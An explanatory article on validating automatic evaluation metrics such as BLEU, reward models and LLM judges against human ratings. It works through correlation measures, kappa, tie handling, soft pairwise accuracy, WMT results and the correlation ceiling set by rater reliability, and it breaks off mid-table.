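# Validating automatic evaluation scores against human judgement

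## What validating an automatic score means

Developers and researchers compare AI models by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In arithmetic the rule is simple, because a sum has one right answer. A translation, a summary or a picture can be good in many ways, and the usual standard is a human rating, which may be a score, a label or a preference between two outputs. But most published scores for open-ended work come from an automatic metric, a program that scores outputs without a person looking at them. Validating a metric means testing whether its scores agree with human ratings well enough for a stated use.

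People do not rate every output because rating is slow and must be repeated for each new version of a model. In *BLEU*, a 2002 IBM paper on machine translation, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues wrote that a human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers wanted to see the effect of changes they made daily. There can also be a lot of text to rate. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) worked with the responses of 63 language models to 500 instructions, about 32,000 texts. If each text took one minute, one person would need more than 500 hours to rate them all once.

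### Three kinds of metric

The oldest kind of automatic score still in wide use counts the words that an output shares with a reference text written by a person. BLEU, the metric that Papineni and colleagues introduced, works this way. In their example, 17 of the 18 words in a good English translation of a Chinese sentence occur in at least one of three reference translations. A clumsy translation, which begins "It is to insure the troops forever hearing", shares 8 of its 14 words. The gap is wider for pairs of neighbouring words, with 10 of 17 shared against 1 of 13. BLEU combines these shares for runs of one to four words into a score between 0 and 1, with a penalty for translations shorter than the references. BLEU does not compare meanings, so "East Asian economy" loses credit if every reference has "economy of East Asia".

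A trained scorer learns from examples what people prefer. It is usually a reward model, a neural network that takes an instruction and a response and returns one number. Developers train it on pairs of responses with the better one marked. In 2024 tests by Gera and colleagues, several reward models with 8 billion parameters ranked language models about as well as general-purpose models many times their size did.

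An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare outputs. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave their judges a user's request and two responses without the models' names, and asked for a brief justification followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. They had the judge compare every pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts picked different winners. Other researchers ask for a score from 0 to 100, or one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good".

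### The usual procedure

A validation normally has four steps, and the one that Papineni and colleagues carried out for BLEU shows them clearly.

1. Collect outputs from several models on the same inputs. The IBM team took translations from three commercial programs and two human translators, and treated all five as "systems".
2. Have people rate the outputs. Ten native speakers of English and ten native speakers of Chinese, none of them a professional translator, rated 250 translations from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).
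3. Score the outputs with the metric. BLEU ranged from 0.05 for the worst program to 0.26 for the better human translator. (The team calculated these scores on all 500 sentences of its test set, from which it had drawn the rated sentences at random.)
4. Calculate the agreement. The correlation between BLEU and the average human score was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Each figure rests on only five points.

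Many recent studies replace the second step with existing ratings. Han and Kim took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors read two anonymous responses to their own request and vote for one.

In the last step, researchers can average each model's scores and correlate the averages, which gives a model-level correlation with one point per model, or they can correlate the scores of single outputs, which gives an output-level correlation. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search engines, describes the same two options for search as agreement on whether a single document is relevant and agreement on the order of the search systems. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists further variants used for LLM judges, such as the share of pairwise preferences on which the judge and people agree. Researchers tend to report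 all of these as agreement with humans, although they support different conclusions.

### Three claims that a validation may support

A metric for generated images has to meet different requirements depending on how it is used. Someone choosing the better of two image generators needs a metric that ranks models correctly. Someone who wants to publish the sentence "75% of this generator's images are right" needs a metric whose number can be taken literally. Someone who wants to throw out bad images one by one needs a metric that can replace a human rater on a single image.

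An LLM judge can rank image generators correctly even when its scores are wrong. Suppose that the judge passes 90% of the images that people call right, but also 30% of the images that people call wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these rates in a worked example. On average, the share of images that the judge passes is then 0.9 times the true share of right images plus 0.3 times the share of wrong ones.

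| Generator | Right according to people | Right according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 84% |

The judge ranks B above A, as people do, but its score for A is too high and its score for B is too low, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. A generator that never produced a right image would still score 30%. A reported 75% would be accurate, but only because the two kinds of error cancel at that value. These errors would not lower a model-level correlation. The judge's share is a linear function of the true share, so with enough images per generator the correlation would be 1, however many generators were tested. More generally, adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, leaves a correlation unchanged. A correlation at either level therefore cannot show that a metric's number means what it appears to mean.

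Real metrics behave like this too. Papineni and colleagues scored the same human translator at 0.35 against four reference translations and at 0.26 against two. The reward models that Gera and colleagues ran have no common scale, with one giving scores between about −0.1 and 0.4 and another between −3,000 and 5,000. The error is harder to notice when the unit looks familiar. One LLM judge in the same study tended to give a model a win rate above 90% where human voters had given it about 80%. Similarly, in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ordered versions of program code much as a human rater did but reported a gap 2.8 times as large. That comparison involved one rater and 20 pairs, and it cannot show whether the judge or the rater was further from the truth.

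The judge in the table ranks the two generators correctly because its error rates are the same for both. If it passed 80% of A's wrong images instead of 30%, A would score 85% and overtake B. Gera and colleagues found such biases in practice. Most of their judges overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first, while GPT-4-0613 ranked 27th by human votes but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. A judge can thus be right about most outputs and still get the order of models wrong if its mistakes are concentrated on one model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats measuring one model and comparing several as separate tasks, and advises against assuming without justification that a judge's error rates are the same for every model.

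Conversely, a metric may rank models well but judge single outputs poorly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the five judges in Han and Kim's study, agreed only weakly with human voters on single comparisons, with a kappa of 0.30 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). Yet its ranking of nine models matched the voters' ranking on all but two of the 36 pairs. Errors that affect all models alike largely cancel over a hundred or so comparisons per pair. Papineni and colleagues relied on the same effect in 2002, and warned that BLEU scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgement. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports this effect for search engines. Language models marked far more documents as relevant than people did, but they did so for every search system, and the order of the systems barely changed.

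This cancelling should not be taken for granted, though it sometimes is. GPT-6 Luna, another of Han and Kim's judges, had a kappa of 0.05 and ordered 15 of the 36 pairs differently from the voters. Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim registered the hypothesis that rankings would hold up despite low agreement on single comparisons, and their data did not support it. The low kappa may be partly due to the voters, since each comparison had only one visitor's vote and another visitor might have voted the other way.

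Anyone who wants a metric to replace raters on single outputs needs to know how much the raters agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a validation that measured this. Five experts labelled 135 examples on three dimensions, and the researchers checked whether the judge agreed with the pooled expert labels as well as pairs of experts agreed with each other. On one dimension the judge's kappa was 0.77, and pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. On another it was 0.82, at the bottom of the experts' range of 0.82 to 0.91. The comparison is slightly favourable to the judge, because pooled labels contain less noise than one expert's. The judge's kappa against individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, which is still respectable. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a two-stage test. A judge must first correlate strongly with the human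 consensus, and then have a kappa within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.80. The second stage is necessary because a judge that consistently scores too high could pass the first.

### How often researchers validate

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, counted how many authors check an LLM judge against people. (NLG is natural language generation, or machine production of text.) They gathered 14,171 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at four language technology conferences. Three language models read each paper and answered four yes-or-no questions, including whether it used an LLM judge and whether people evaluated the outputs. Another model checked the combined answers against the text. The researchers then kept the 3,334 papers on the 30 most frequent text-generation tasks, leaving out work such as programming and mathematics,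 where an output can be checked by running it or comparing it with a known answer. On a sample of 110 papers that researchers had labelled by hand, the automatic answers were right about LLM judges in 95% of cases and about human evaluation in 90%.

Of the 3,334 papers, 679 used an LLM judge and 433 used both a judge and human raters, but only 254 explicitly compared the two. The abstract reports this as fewer than 8% of all papers, which makes the comparison look rarer than it is, since most of the papers had no LLM judge to validate. The share is 37.4% among papers with a judge and 58.7% among papers with both a judge and human raters. The 58.7% is arguably more worrying, because the remaining 179 papers had already collected human ratings. In 76.3% of those 179 papers, the judge and the human raters had assessed at least one criterion in common.

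The share of papers using LLM judges grew from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when it overtook the share using human evaluation, at 43%. In 2025, 16% of all papers compared a judge with people, or about one for every three that used a judge. Yang and colleagues found that, after allowing for year, task and conference, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to also include human evaluation.

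These counts are uncertain. When two annotators checked the same paper for a comparison between the judge and people, they agreed on whether there was one in only 75.6% of 90 papers. The method also does not count someone else's published validation of the same judge, even if authors relied on it. Among the comparisons reported in 70 papers that the team read by hand, correlations were moderately high for overall quality, but the median for fluency and for coherence was near or below 0.4. For older metrics, it is often unclear what a validation would have to test. In a sample of 50 papers, authors named the quality that a metric was supposed to measure for between 21% and 36% of the metrics they mentioned.

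When researchers do validate a metric, they follow no common plan. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how developers of well-known metrics had first tested them, and called the practice unstructured. The developers used different tasks, data, correlation coefficients and significance tests, and their human ratings varied in quality and number. Nearly all reported good agreement, but their results are not comparable and do not support the same claim. BLEU, its counterpart for summaries ROUGE, and AlpacaEval's length-controlled score, which comes from a GPT-4 judge, were first validated at the level of models. Prometheus, a language model trained to grade by a rubric, was first validated on single outputs.

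Later tests have often failed to settle how well a score agrees with human judgement. According to Oliva and colleagues, one team found in 2013 that the most popular variant of ROUGE agreed least with people on news summaries, and another team, using different data, found in 2017 that it agreed best. LLM judges have the same problem. The first validation of RAGAS, a 2024 set of metrics for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, relied on two annotators.

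## Measuring agreement between a metric and human raters

Researchers use about half a dozen measures of agreement, and on the same data these can give very different answers. An invented example shows how different. Suppose that people and an automatic metric each score five models, with these averages:

| Model | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 41 |
| B | 60 | 58 |
| C | 80 | 84 |
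| D | 82 | 82 |
| E | 84 | 80 |

The metric's score is always within 4 points of the human score, and it separates the two weaker models from the three stronger ones. But the metric ranks the three stronger models in the opposite order from the human raters.

### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

The Pearson correlation, usually written r, measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With human scores x and metric scores y, whose means are x̄ and ȳ, the formula is

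r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

In the example the means are 69.2 and 69.0. Model A is 29.2 below the first and 28 below the second, so it adds 29.2 × 28, or about 818, to the top of the fraction. The five products add up to 1,410 and the bottom of the fraction is about 1,428, so r is 0.99. More than half of the 1,410 comes from model A, and r for C, D and E alone would be −1. One very weak model can therefore bring Pearson close to 1 even if the metric gets the order of the others wrong.

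Spearman's correlation, ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If no scores are tied, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. C and E are each two ranks out, so Σd² is 8 and ρ is 1 − 48/120, or 0.60. The size of the gaps plays no part. If people had scored the three best models 80, 80.1 and 80.2, ρ would still be 0.60.

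Kendall's correlation, τ, is based on whether a metric and human raters put each pair of models in the same order. Five models form ten pairs, and if the metric orders seven as people do and three the other way round, τ is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.40. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric orders as people do, here 70%. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* that the two measures carry the same information, because without ties τ is always twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. The 70% sounds much better than the 0.40 because a metric that ordered pairs at random would average 50% pairwise accuracy but a τ of 0.

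The same metric therefore scores 0.99 or 0.40 depending on the correlation measure, and both figures are correct. Someone who used it to pick the best of the five models would choose C, which people rank third, and lose 4 points of human score. Pearson is high because 4 points is small compared with the gap to A and B. The rank measures are lower because they give swapping two nearly equal models the same weight as swapping the best and the worst.

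WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, has compared metrics with human ratings since 2007, and its organisers have changed their main system-level measure of agreement three times. According to Thompson and colleagues, they began with Spearman correlation because it assumes little about the scores. They moved to Pearson in 2014 after noticing that Spearman gives no partial credit when two translation systems are close in quality. In 2021 they moved to pairwise accuracy, partly because a few outlying systems could dominate Pearson, but pairwise accuracy also gives no partial credit for close systems. Soft pairwise accuracy, adopted in 2024, is an attempt to avoid both problems.

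### Labels and absolute errors

For labels such as "pass" and "fail", researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of cases on which two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual frequencies. Suppose a company releases only models that score above 81. D and E would pass on the human scores, and C and D would pass on the metric. The two sets of labels match on A, B and D, so observed agreement is 0.6. Two of the five models pass on each, so chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.6 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.17. With a cutoff of 70, C, D and E would pass on both, and kappa would be 1. When labels come from dividing a scale in two, kappa depends heavily on the cutoff.

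Correcting for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the other. In a new task for 2026, WMT (2026) asked for programs that detect error-free translations, and included a baseline that labels every translation as faulty. If 90% of the translations contain an error, this baseline agrees with human raters 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. The organisers chose the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation of two yes-or-no labels, because they expected such an imbalance. Unweighted kappa also counts all disagreements equally, so on a five-label scale, "Bad" against "Very Bad" counts as much as "Very Good" against "Very Bad". Weighted versions of kappa avoid this.

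Mean absolute error is the average distance between the metric's score and the human score, regardless of direction. In the example it is (1 + 2 + 4 + 0 + 4)/5, or 2.2 points. It is the only measure here that changes if the metric adds 20 points to every score (assuming that the scale has no upper limit):

| Measure | Original metric | Metric with 20 points added |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.99 | 0.99 |
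| Spearman | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Kendall | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Mean absolute error | 2.2 | 19.8 |

The mean signed error, in which errors in opposite directions cancel, is also useful to report. It is −0.2 for the original metric and 19.8 for the shifted one. When the signed and absolute errors are equally large, as they are for the shifted metric, all the errors go in the same direction, and subtracting a constant removes most of the error.

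Mean absolute error is meaningful only when the metric and the human raters use the same scale, so it can't be used to compare a BLEU score between 0 and 1 with a human rating between 1 and 5. It also doesn't measure whether the metric ranks models in the same order as the human raters do. A metric that gave C, D and E 82 points each would not rank them at all, yet its mean absolute error on those three models would be 1.3, compared with 2.7 for the metric in the example.

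### Ties

Two single outputs often get exactly the same score, which almost never happens with averages over hundreds of outputs. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, collected the scores of 32 metrics on 30 sets of human ratings. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, had a tie rate of 0.45 when it gave one score from 1 to 5, and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 100. The rate fell to 0.02 when the researchers averaged ten answers on the longer scale. Human ratings also contain ties. In a well-known set of summaries that three people rated from 1 to 5, the averaged fluency ratings had a tie rate of 0.53.

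It is not obvious how to count a tie. A common version of Kendall's coefficient, τ-b, leaves ties out of the top of the fraction and makes the bottom smaller than the total number of pairs:

τ-b = (agreeing − opposed) / √[(agreeing + opposed + tied by people only) × (agreeing + opposed + tied by the metric only)]

If the metric in the example gave C, D and E the same score, it would have seven agreeing pairs, no opposed pairs and three ties. τ-b would be 7/√(7 × 10), or 0.84, about double the original 0.40. Pairwise accuracy would stay at 70% if ties counted as mistakes. The right way to treat ties depends on how the metric will be used. Ties do little harm when a human rater can judge the tied cases, but they don't help someone who must choose immediately.

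Since 2023, WMT has evaluated metrics on single translations with a version of pairwise accuracy that gives credit when the metric and the human raters both score two translations equally. Many metrics produce long decimals that almost never match exactly, so the calculation treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. It uses the threshold that gives the metric the highest accuracy. If the raters had given C, D and E 82 points each, a threshold of 5 would raise the example metric's accuracy from 70% to 100%.

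When an accuracy measure gives credit for ties, a metric that gives every translation of a passage the same score gets credit for every pair that people tied. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, report the accuracy of two such metrics on English–German data from 2024. That year's organisers had included them as probes, and neither used the translation. Both scored 0.429, compared with 0.431 for BLEU.

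### Soft pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy gives a metric full credit or none for each pair of models. Thompson and colleagues object that anyone properly comparing two systems also checks whether the difference could be due to chance. For each pair, their soft version compares how strong the evidence of a difference is in the metric's scores and in the human ratings.

1. Take the difference between the two models' average human scores.
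2. For every input, swap the two models' scores or leave them as they are, at random, and calculate the difference again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Find the share of these shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. This share is a p-value. It is near 0 if the first model is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and near 0.5 if the two are about equal.
4. Repeat the first three steps with the metric's scores.
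5. Give the metric a credit of 1 minus the distance between the two p-values.

Soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs. In the five-model example, seven of the ten pairs have gaps of at least 17 points in both the human and the metric scores. With a reasonable number of rated outputs, each of these would earn a credit of nearly 1. Suppose the evidence on the other three pairs is weak. For the two pairs with a gap of 2 points, the human scores give a p-value of 0.3 and the metric's scores, which point the other way, give 0.7, so each pair earns a credit of 0.6. For C and E, which have a gap of 4 points, the p-values are 0.15 and 0.85, so the credit is 0.3. The average is (7 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3)/10 = 0.85, compared with an ordinary pairwise accuracy of 0.70.

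If people rated many more outputs and the averages stayed the same, the p-values would move towards 0 and 1, the credit for the three reversed pairs would disappear, and soft pairwise accuracy would fall to 0.70 as well. The score therefore depends partly on the number of outputs, which makes results from test sets of different sizes hard to compare. A metric can also lose credit on a pair it ranks correctly. If people clearly prefer one model (p = 0.01) and the metric scores the same one higher but with little evidence (p = 0.45), the metric gets 0.56 for that pair instead of 1.

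Thompson and colleagues tested soft pairwise accuracy on six sets of WMT data from 2022 and 2023, each with 12 to 15 translation systems. When they left out systems at random, the ranking of metrics changed less under soft than under ordinary pairwise accuracy in all six sets. The confidence intervals were also narrower. The soft measure separated more metrics, too. The 14 systems for English–German in 2022 form 91 pairs, so ordinary pairwise accuracy can take 92 values, but the 21 metrics in the test shared only 11 of them, and five tied at 0.769. Under the soft measure, all 21 had different values. Across the six sets, the soft measure increased the number of statistically significant differences between metrics by 31% on average.

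Based on these results, WMT made soft pairwise accuracy its official model-level measure in 2024. The results show that it is steadier than ordinary pairwise accuracy, the old measure, and makes finer distinctions. Whether it also picks better metrics cannot be shown because, as Thompson and colleagues say, nobody knows the true ranking of metrics. The practical difference may be small. When the organisers of the 2025 task checked their results with ordinary pairwise accuracy, no metric's score moved by more than 0.033, although the number of groups of metrics they could tell apart fell from 20 to 10.

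### One point per model or one per output

All of these measures work on either model averages or single outputs, but the results can be very different. Averaging usually raises the correlation because it reduces chance errors. Suppose an output's human score is its model's true quality plus a chance error, and its metric score is the same true quality plus an unrelated error. If true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points across models and each error has a standard deviation of 30, the correlation across all single outputs is 100/(100 + 900), or 0.10. Averaging 100 outputs per model cuts the error variance from 900 to 9, which raises the correlation to 100/(100 + 9), or 0.92. Among the outputs of any one model, however, the metric's scores are still uncorrelated with the human scores.

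Metrics can agree with human raters much more closely when comparing models than when comparing the outputs of a single model. Averaged over the data that Gao and colleagues collected, BLEU had a model-level correlation of 0.52 but a correlation of −0.01 among a single model's outputs. COMET, a trained scorer for translation, had correlations of 0.73 and −0.01, though much of the data was not translation. GPT-4 Turbo did better on both, with 0.92 and 0.35.

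A metric can agree well with human raters at one level and poorly at the other, as two versions of the five-model example show. In the first, the metric gives every output of model A 41 points, every output of B 58, and so on. The model-level Pearson correlation is still 0.99, but the metric cannot distinguish a model's good outputs from its bad ones. In the second, the metric's score for each output is the human score plus a fixed offset for the model: +1 for A, −2 for B, +4 for C, 0 for D and −4 for E. The correlation within each model's outputs is now 1, but averaging does not remove an error shared by all of a model's outputs, so the three best models are still in reverse order and τ is still 0.40.

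In an early study of text generation, *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, Shimorina (2018) compared metrics with human ratings at two levels, single texts and whole programs, and the results appeared to conflict. The study covered nine programs from the WebNLG competition, which turn database facts into sentences. Crowdworkers rated the programs' texts for 223 inputs on correct content, grammar and fluency, and Shimorina correlated each rating with three word-matching metrics. Across single texts, all nine Spearman correlations were statistically significant, ranging from 0.49 to 0.73, but across programs, only the correlation between METEOR and correct content was significant.

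This appears to be the opposite of the usual pattern in translation, where metrics do better on averages, but the difference may be due to sample size rather than the metrics. The correlations for single texts are based on about 2,000 points and those for programs on nine. With nine points, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant, so a high correlation could still fall short. Shimorina also notes that significance is easier to reach with more data.

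### Ways of grouping outputs

"Output-level correlation" is itself ambiguous, because researchers group the outputs in different ways. Gao and colleagues distinguish these:

| Grouping | What the calculation compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All together | Every output with every other, in one list | Several at once |
| By input | Different models' outputs for the same input, averaged over inputs | Which answer to this request is best? |
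| By model | One model's outputs for different inputs, averaged over models | Which of this model's outputs are good? |
| Model level | Each model's average | Which model is best? |

Combining the four groupings with Pearson, Spearman and Kendall gives twelve measures, and any two of them ranked metrics differently. To find which were most dependable, Gao and colleagues split the inputs of each dataset in half at random, ranked the 32 metrics on each half, and compared the two rankings. Pearson on all outputs together gave the most consistent rankings, with a Kendall correlation of 0.77 between the halves. Model-level Spearman and Kendall gave the least consistent ones, at 0.49 each, while model-level Pearson reached 0.70. The same measure came first, and the same two last, in a second test of how well each measure could tell pairs of metrics apart. The rank measures did poorly partly because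 some datasets had only five models. With five models and no ties, Kendall can take only eleven values, so some of the 32 metrics must get the same value.

These results favour pooling all outputs, but a measure can be consistently wrong. DiIanni and Deutsch ranked 26 metrics by pooled Pearson correlation on the English–German data from 2024. One of the probes, which read only the source text, came 13th with 0.26, well ahead of BLEU at 0.15. Some sentences are hard for every system, so a metric that detects them will correlate with human scores across the pooled outputs even if it cannot distinguish good from bad translations of the same sentence.

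Grouping by input removes this advantage, since the probe then gives all competing translations the same score. But each group is small. If all translations of a sentence are perfect except one with a trivial mistake, that one becomes an extreme outlier, and the correlation for that sentence depends almost entirely on it.

DiIanni and Deutsch therefore propose to correlate differences in scores. For every input, they take each pair of translations and calculate by how much people and the metric rate the first above the second, and also the second above the first. They collect these differences from all inputs in one long list and calculate a single Pearson correlation. Since every difference occurs once with each sign, the means are zero and the formula becomes

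Σ(Δx × Δy) / √[ΣΔx² × ΣΔy²]

where Δx is a difference in human scores and Δy the matching difference in metric scores. When every model has answered every input, this gives the same result as subtracting from each score the average for its input and then pooling. Hard sentences no longer help a metric, and a trivial mistake counts as trivial because the calculation weighs it against the differences in the whole dataset.

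The new measure ranked the source-only probe joint last, with a correlation of 0. Another probe, which read the translation but not the source and so could judge little beyond style, ranked 16th, down from 6th under WMT's pairwise accuracy with tie calibration. For the same language pair in the 2023 data, WMT had collected two extra rounds of human ratings. Treated as metrics, these ranked 1st and 2nd under the new measure, but 5th and 8th under tie-calibrated accuracy.

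The case for the new measure is good, though it assumes that a second human rater ought to beat every metric. The measure also reflects a preference about which errors matter most. DiIanni and Deutsch built artificial metrics that each detected one type of translation error perfectly. Under their measure, a metric's rating correlated mostly with how serious its error type was, whereas under tie-calibrated accuracy it correlated mostly with how often the error occurred. Someone who cares about many small slips may therefore want the older measure. The new measure is also sensitive to a single extreme score, as Pearson always is.

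### The WMT25 results

The 2025 round of the WMT evaluation task is the clearest recent example of results differing between the two levels. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested 48 metrics on translations in 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 systems for most pairs. The table gives averages over the 14 pairs that had a professional reference translation. The measure for single passages is tie-calibrated accuracy, grouped by input.

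| Metric | Uses the reference | Model level (soft pairwise accuracy) | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| Source-only probe | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 are general-purpose language models given a simple prompt, and TASER-Ref is a judge built on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. YiSi-1, which dates from 2019, compares the meanings of words in the translation and the reference, and chrF counts the character sequences they share. The large language models were best at ranking translation systems. On single passages, YiSi-1 came first and chrF second, and even BLEU did better than GPT-4.1.

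Lavie and colleagues call the success of the old metrics surprising, since trained metrics had done better in previous years, and they do not claim to have explained it. They mention that the texts were harder and longer than before, that there were fewer passages per language pair, and that translation quality varied more. They could rule out the choice of model-level measure as the cause, because ordinary pairwise accuracy gave much the same scores.

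Much of the gap on single passages between the language models and the reference-based metrics may come from the reference and not from the type of metric. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 worked without the reference, while YiSi-1, chrF and BLEU are built around it. TASER scored 0.549 on single passages with the reference and 0.499 without. In the two language pairs without references, GPT-4.1 scored 0.496, ahead of COMETKiwi, a trained baseline that needs no reference, at 0.485. Relying on references also has a drawback, since the model-level scores of YiSi-1, chrF, BLEU and two similar baselines were about 0.15 lower in language pairs where people had rated the reference itself poorly than in pairs where they had rated it best.

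The models in this test are now old. WMT (2026) has since repeated the task at both levels, with newer language models among the planned baselines. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the organisers' findings, subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

### Matching the measure to the claim

Model-level pairwise accuracy, or its soft version, is the natural measure for the claim that a metric ranks models correctly, because it counts the decisions that a user of the ranking would make. How high it should be depends on the number of models. Reporting Pearson correlation as well helps show whether the metric's mistakes are between close models or distant ones. Users also need to know how large a gap in metric scores must be before people would notice it. In the WMT25 data, a gap of 0.87 BLEU points (on a scale of 0 to 100) had an 80% chance of being statistically significant for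 BLEU itself. Lavie and colleagues put the gap needed for an 80% chance that human ratings also differed significantly at 3.0 points. With GPT-4.1 as the metric, the corresponding gaps were 1.5 and 6.1.

The right test of whether a score can be taken literally is the error in each model's average score, measured in the units of the human scale. The mean signed error is not enough, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The LLM judge described earlier scored one image generator 10 points too high and the other 6 points too low, so its mean signed error is only 2 points, while its mean absolute error is 8. If the metric and the raters use different scales, researchers must first convert one scale to the other, and should then measure the error on models they did not use to work out the conversion.

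If raters assign labels, kappa is a suitable test of whether a metric can replace a rater on single outputs, provided that the raters' kappa with each other is reported alongside it. If they assign scores, the correlation should be calculated within groups that suit the decision the metric will be used for. Outputs should be grouped by input if the metric will pick the best of several answers to one request. IWSLT, a speech translation conference, does this with τ-b in its *Speech Translation Metrics track*, and compares whole systems with soft pairwise accuracy. If the metric will be used to throw out one generator's bad images, grouping by model is better because differences between generators then can't raise the correlation. A metric whose correlation within models is as low as BLEU's in the data of Gao and colleagues (−0.01) would throw out images more or less at random.

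## Human ratings as the standard of comparison

Correlation, kappa and pairwise accuracy all treat any disagreement with human ratings as the metric's error. But people disagree with one another, so a low correlation may come from noisy ratings rather than a poor metric. Raters can also agree closely while judging something other than the quality the benchmark is supposed to rank.

### Reliability and the correlation ceiling

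Reliability is how consistently raters give the same answers. For the average score of a panel, a standard measure is the correlation to expect between that panel and a second one of the same size, made up of similar people rating the same outputs. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study that collected ratings of meaning, calculates this from the reliability of a single rater with the Spearman–Brown formula:

Rₙ = n × R₁ / [1 + (n − 1) × R₁]

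where R₁ is the reliability of one rater and Rₙ that of the average of n raters.

Three experts scored the machine-written news summaries in the SummEval collection for relevance (whether a summary picks out the important content). In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) put the reliability of one expert's relevance scores at 0.453. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 1.359/1.906, or 0.713, for the average of three experts' scores.

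The reliability rises because independent errors partly cancel. About 45.3% of the variance in one expert's scores reflects real differences between summaries, as experts of this kind see them, and the other 54.7% is noise. Averaging three experts' scores preserves the real differences and cuts the noise to a third, or 18.2, so the real share becomes 45.3/(45.3 + 18.2), which is again 0.713. Each further rater adds less. A reliability of 0.90 would take eleven experts, and *SCRIBE* estimates that its ratings would need about 14 raters per item without context and 25 to 29 with context.

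Even a perfect metric would not correlate perfectly with the average of three experts. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the limit. Let T be an output's true score, meaning the average that an endless supply of similar raters would give it, and let Y be the average from the actual panel. The panel's errors average out to zero for any given output, so the covariance of T and Y is just the variance of T, and

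correlation(T, Y) = Var(T) / √[Var(T) × Var(Y)] = √[Var(T) / Var(Y)]

Two independent panels share only T, so the correlation between them is Var(T)/Var(Y), which is the reliability. The correlation ceiling is therefore the square root of the reliability. For the three experts' relevance scores, the ceiling is 0.845. The ceiling is higher than the reliability because a perfect metric, unlike a second panel, adds no noise.

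Researchers often estimate reliability by splitting the raters into two halves at random. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) did this for ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph, with about seven ratings per image. The two halves correlated at 0.356 on average. The Spearman–Brown formula with n = 2 turns this into a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of ratings, and the square root is 0.72. (The study itself gives a ceiling of 0.737.)

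Many datasets have more ratings for some outputs than for others, and raters disagree more about some outputs than about others. Cumlin's version of the ceiling allows for both:

ceiling = √[1 − (average squared standard error of the outputs' scores) / (variance of the outputs' scores)]

Cumlin suggests predicting the correlation between two groups of raters only when there are at least 50 outputs with at least three ratings each. To test the method, Cumlin split the raters of four datasets in half and used one half's ratings to predict the correlation between the halves. The predicted and observed correlations were 0.798 and 0.801 for one set of speech recordings, and 0.734 and 0.728 for films. The prediction was less accurate for a second set of speech recordings, on which raters agreed much less (0.258 predicted, 0.297 observed).

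### Correcting a correlation for noise

Dividing a metric's correlation by the ceiling estimates how well the metric would correlate with noise-free scores. Narayanan's largest LLM judge had a correlation of 0.594 with the three experts on relevance. Dividing that by the ceiling of 0.845 gives 0.70.

The correction is most useful when a metric seems to do worse on some outputs than on others. Cumlin applied it to DNSMOS Pro, a trained scorer of speech quality:

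| Recordings | Correlation with people | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 92% |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 96% |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 76% |
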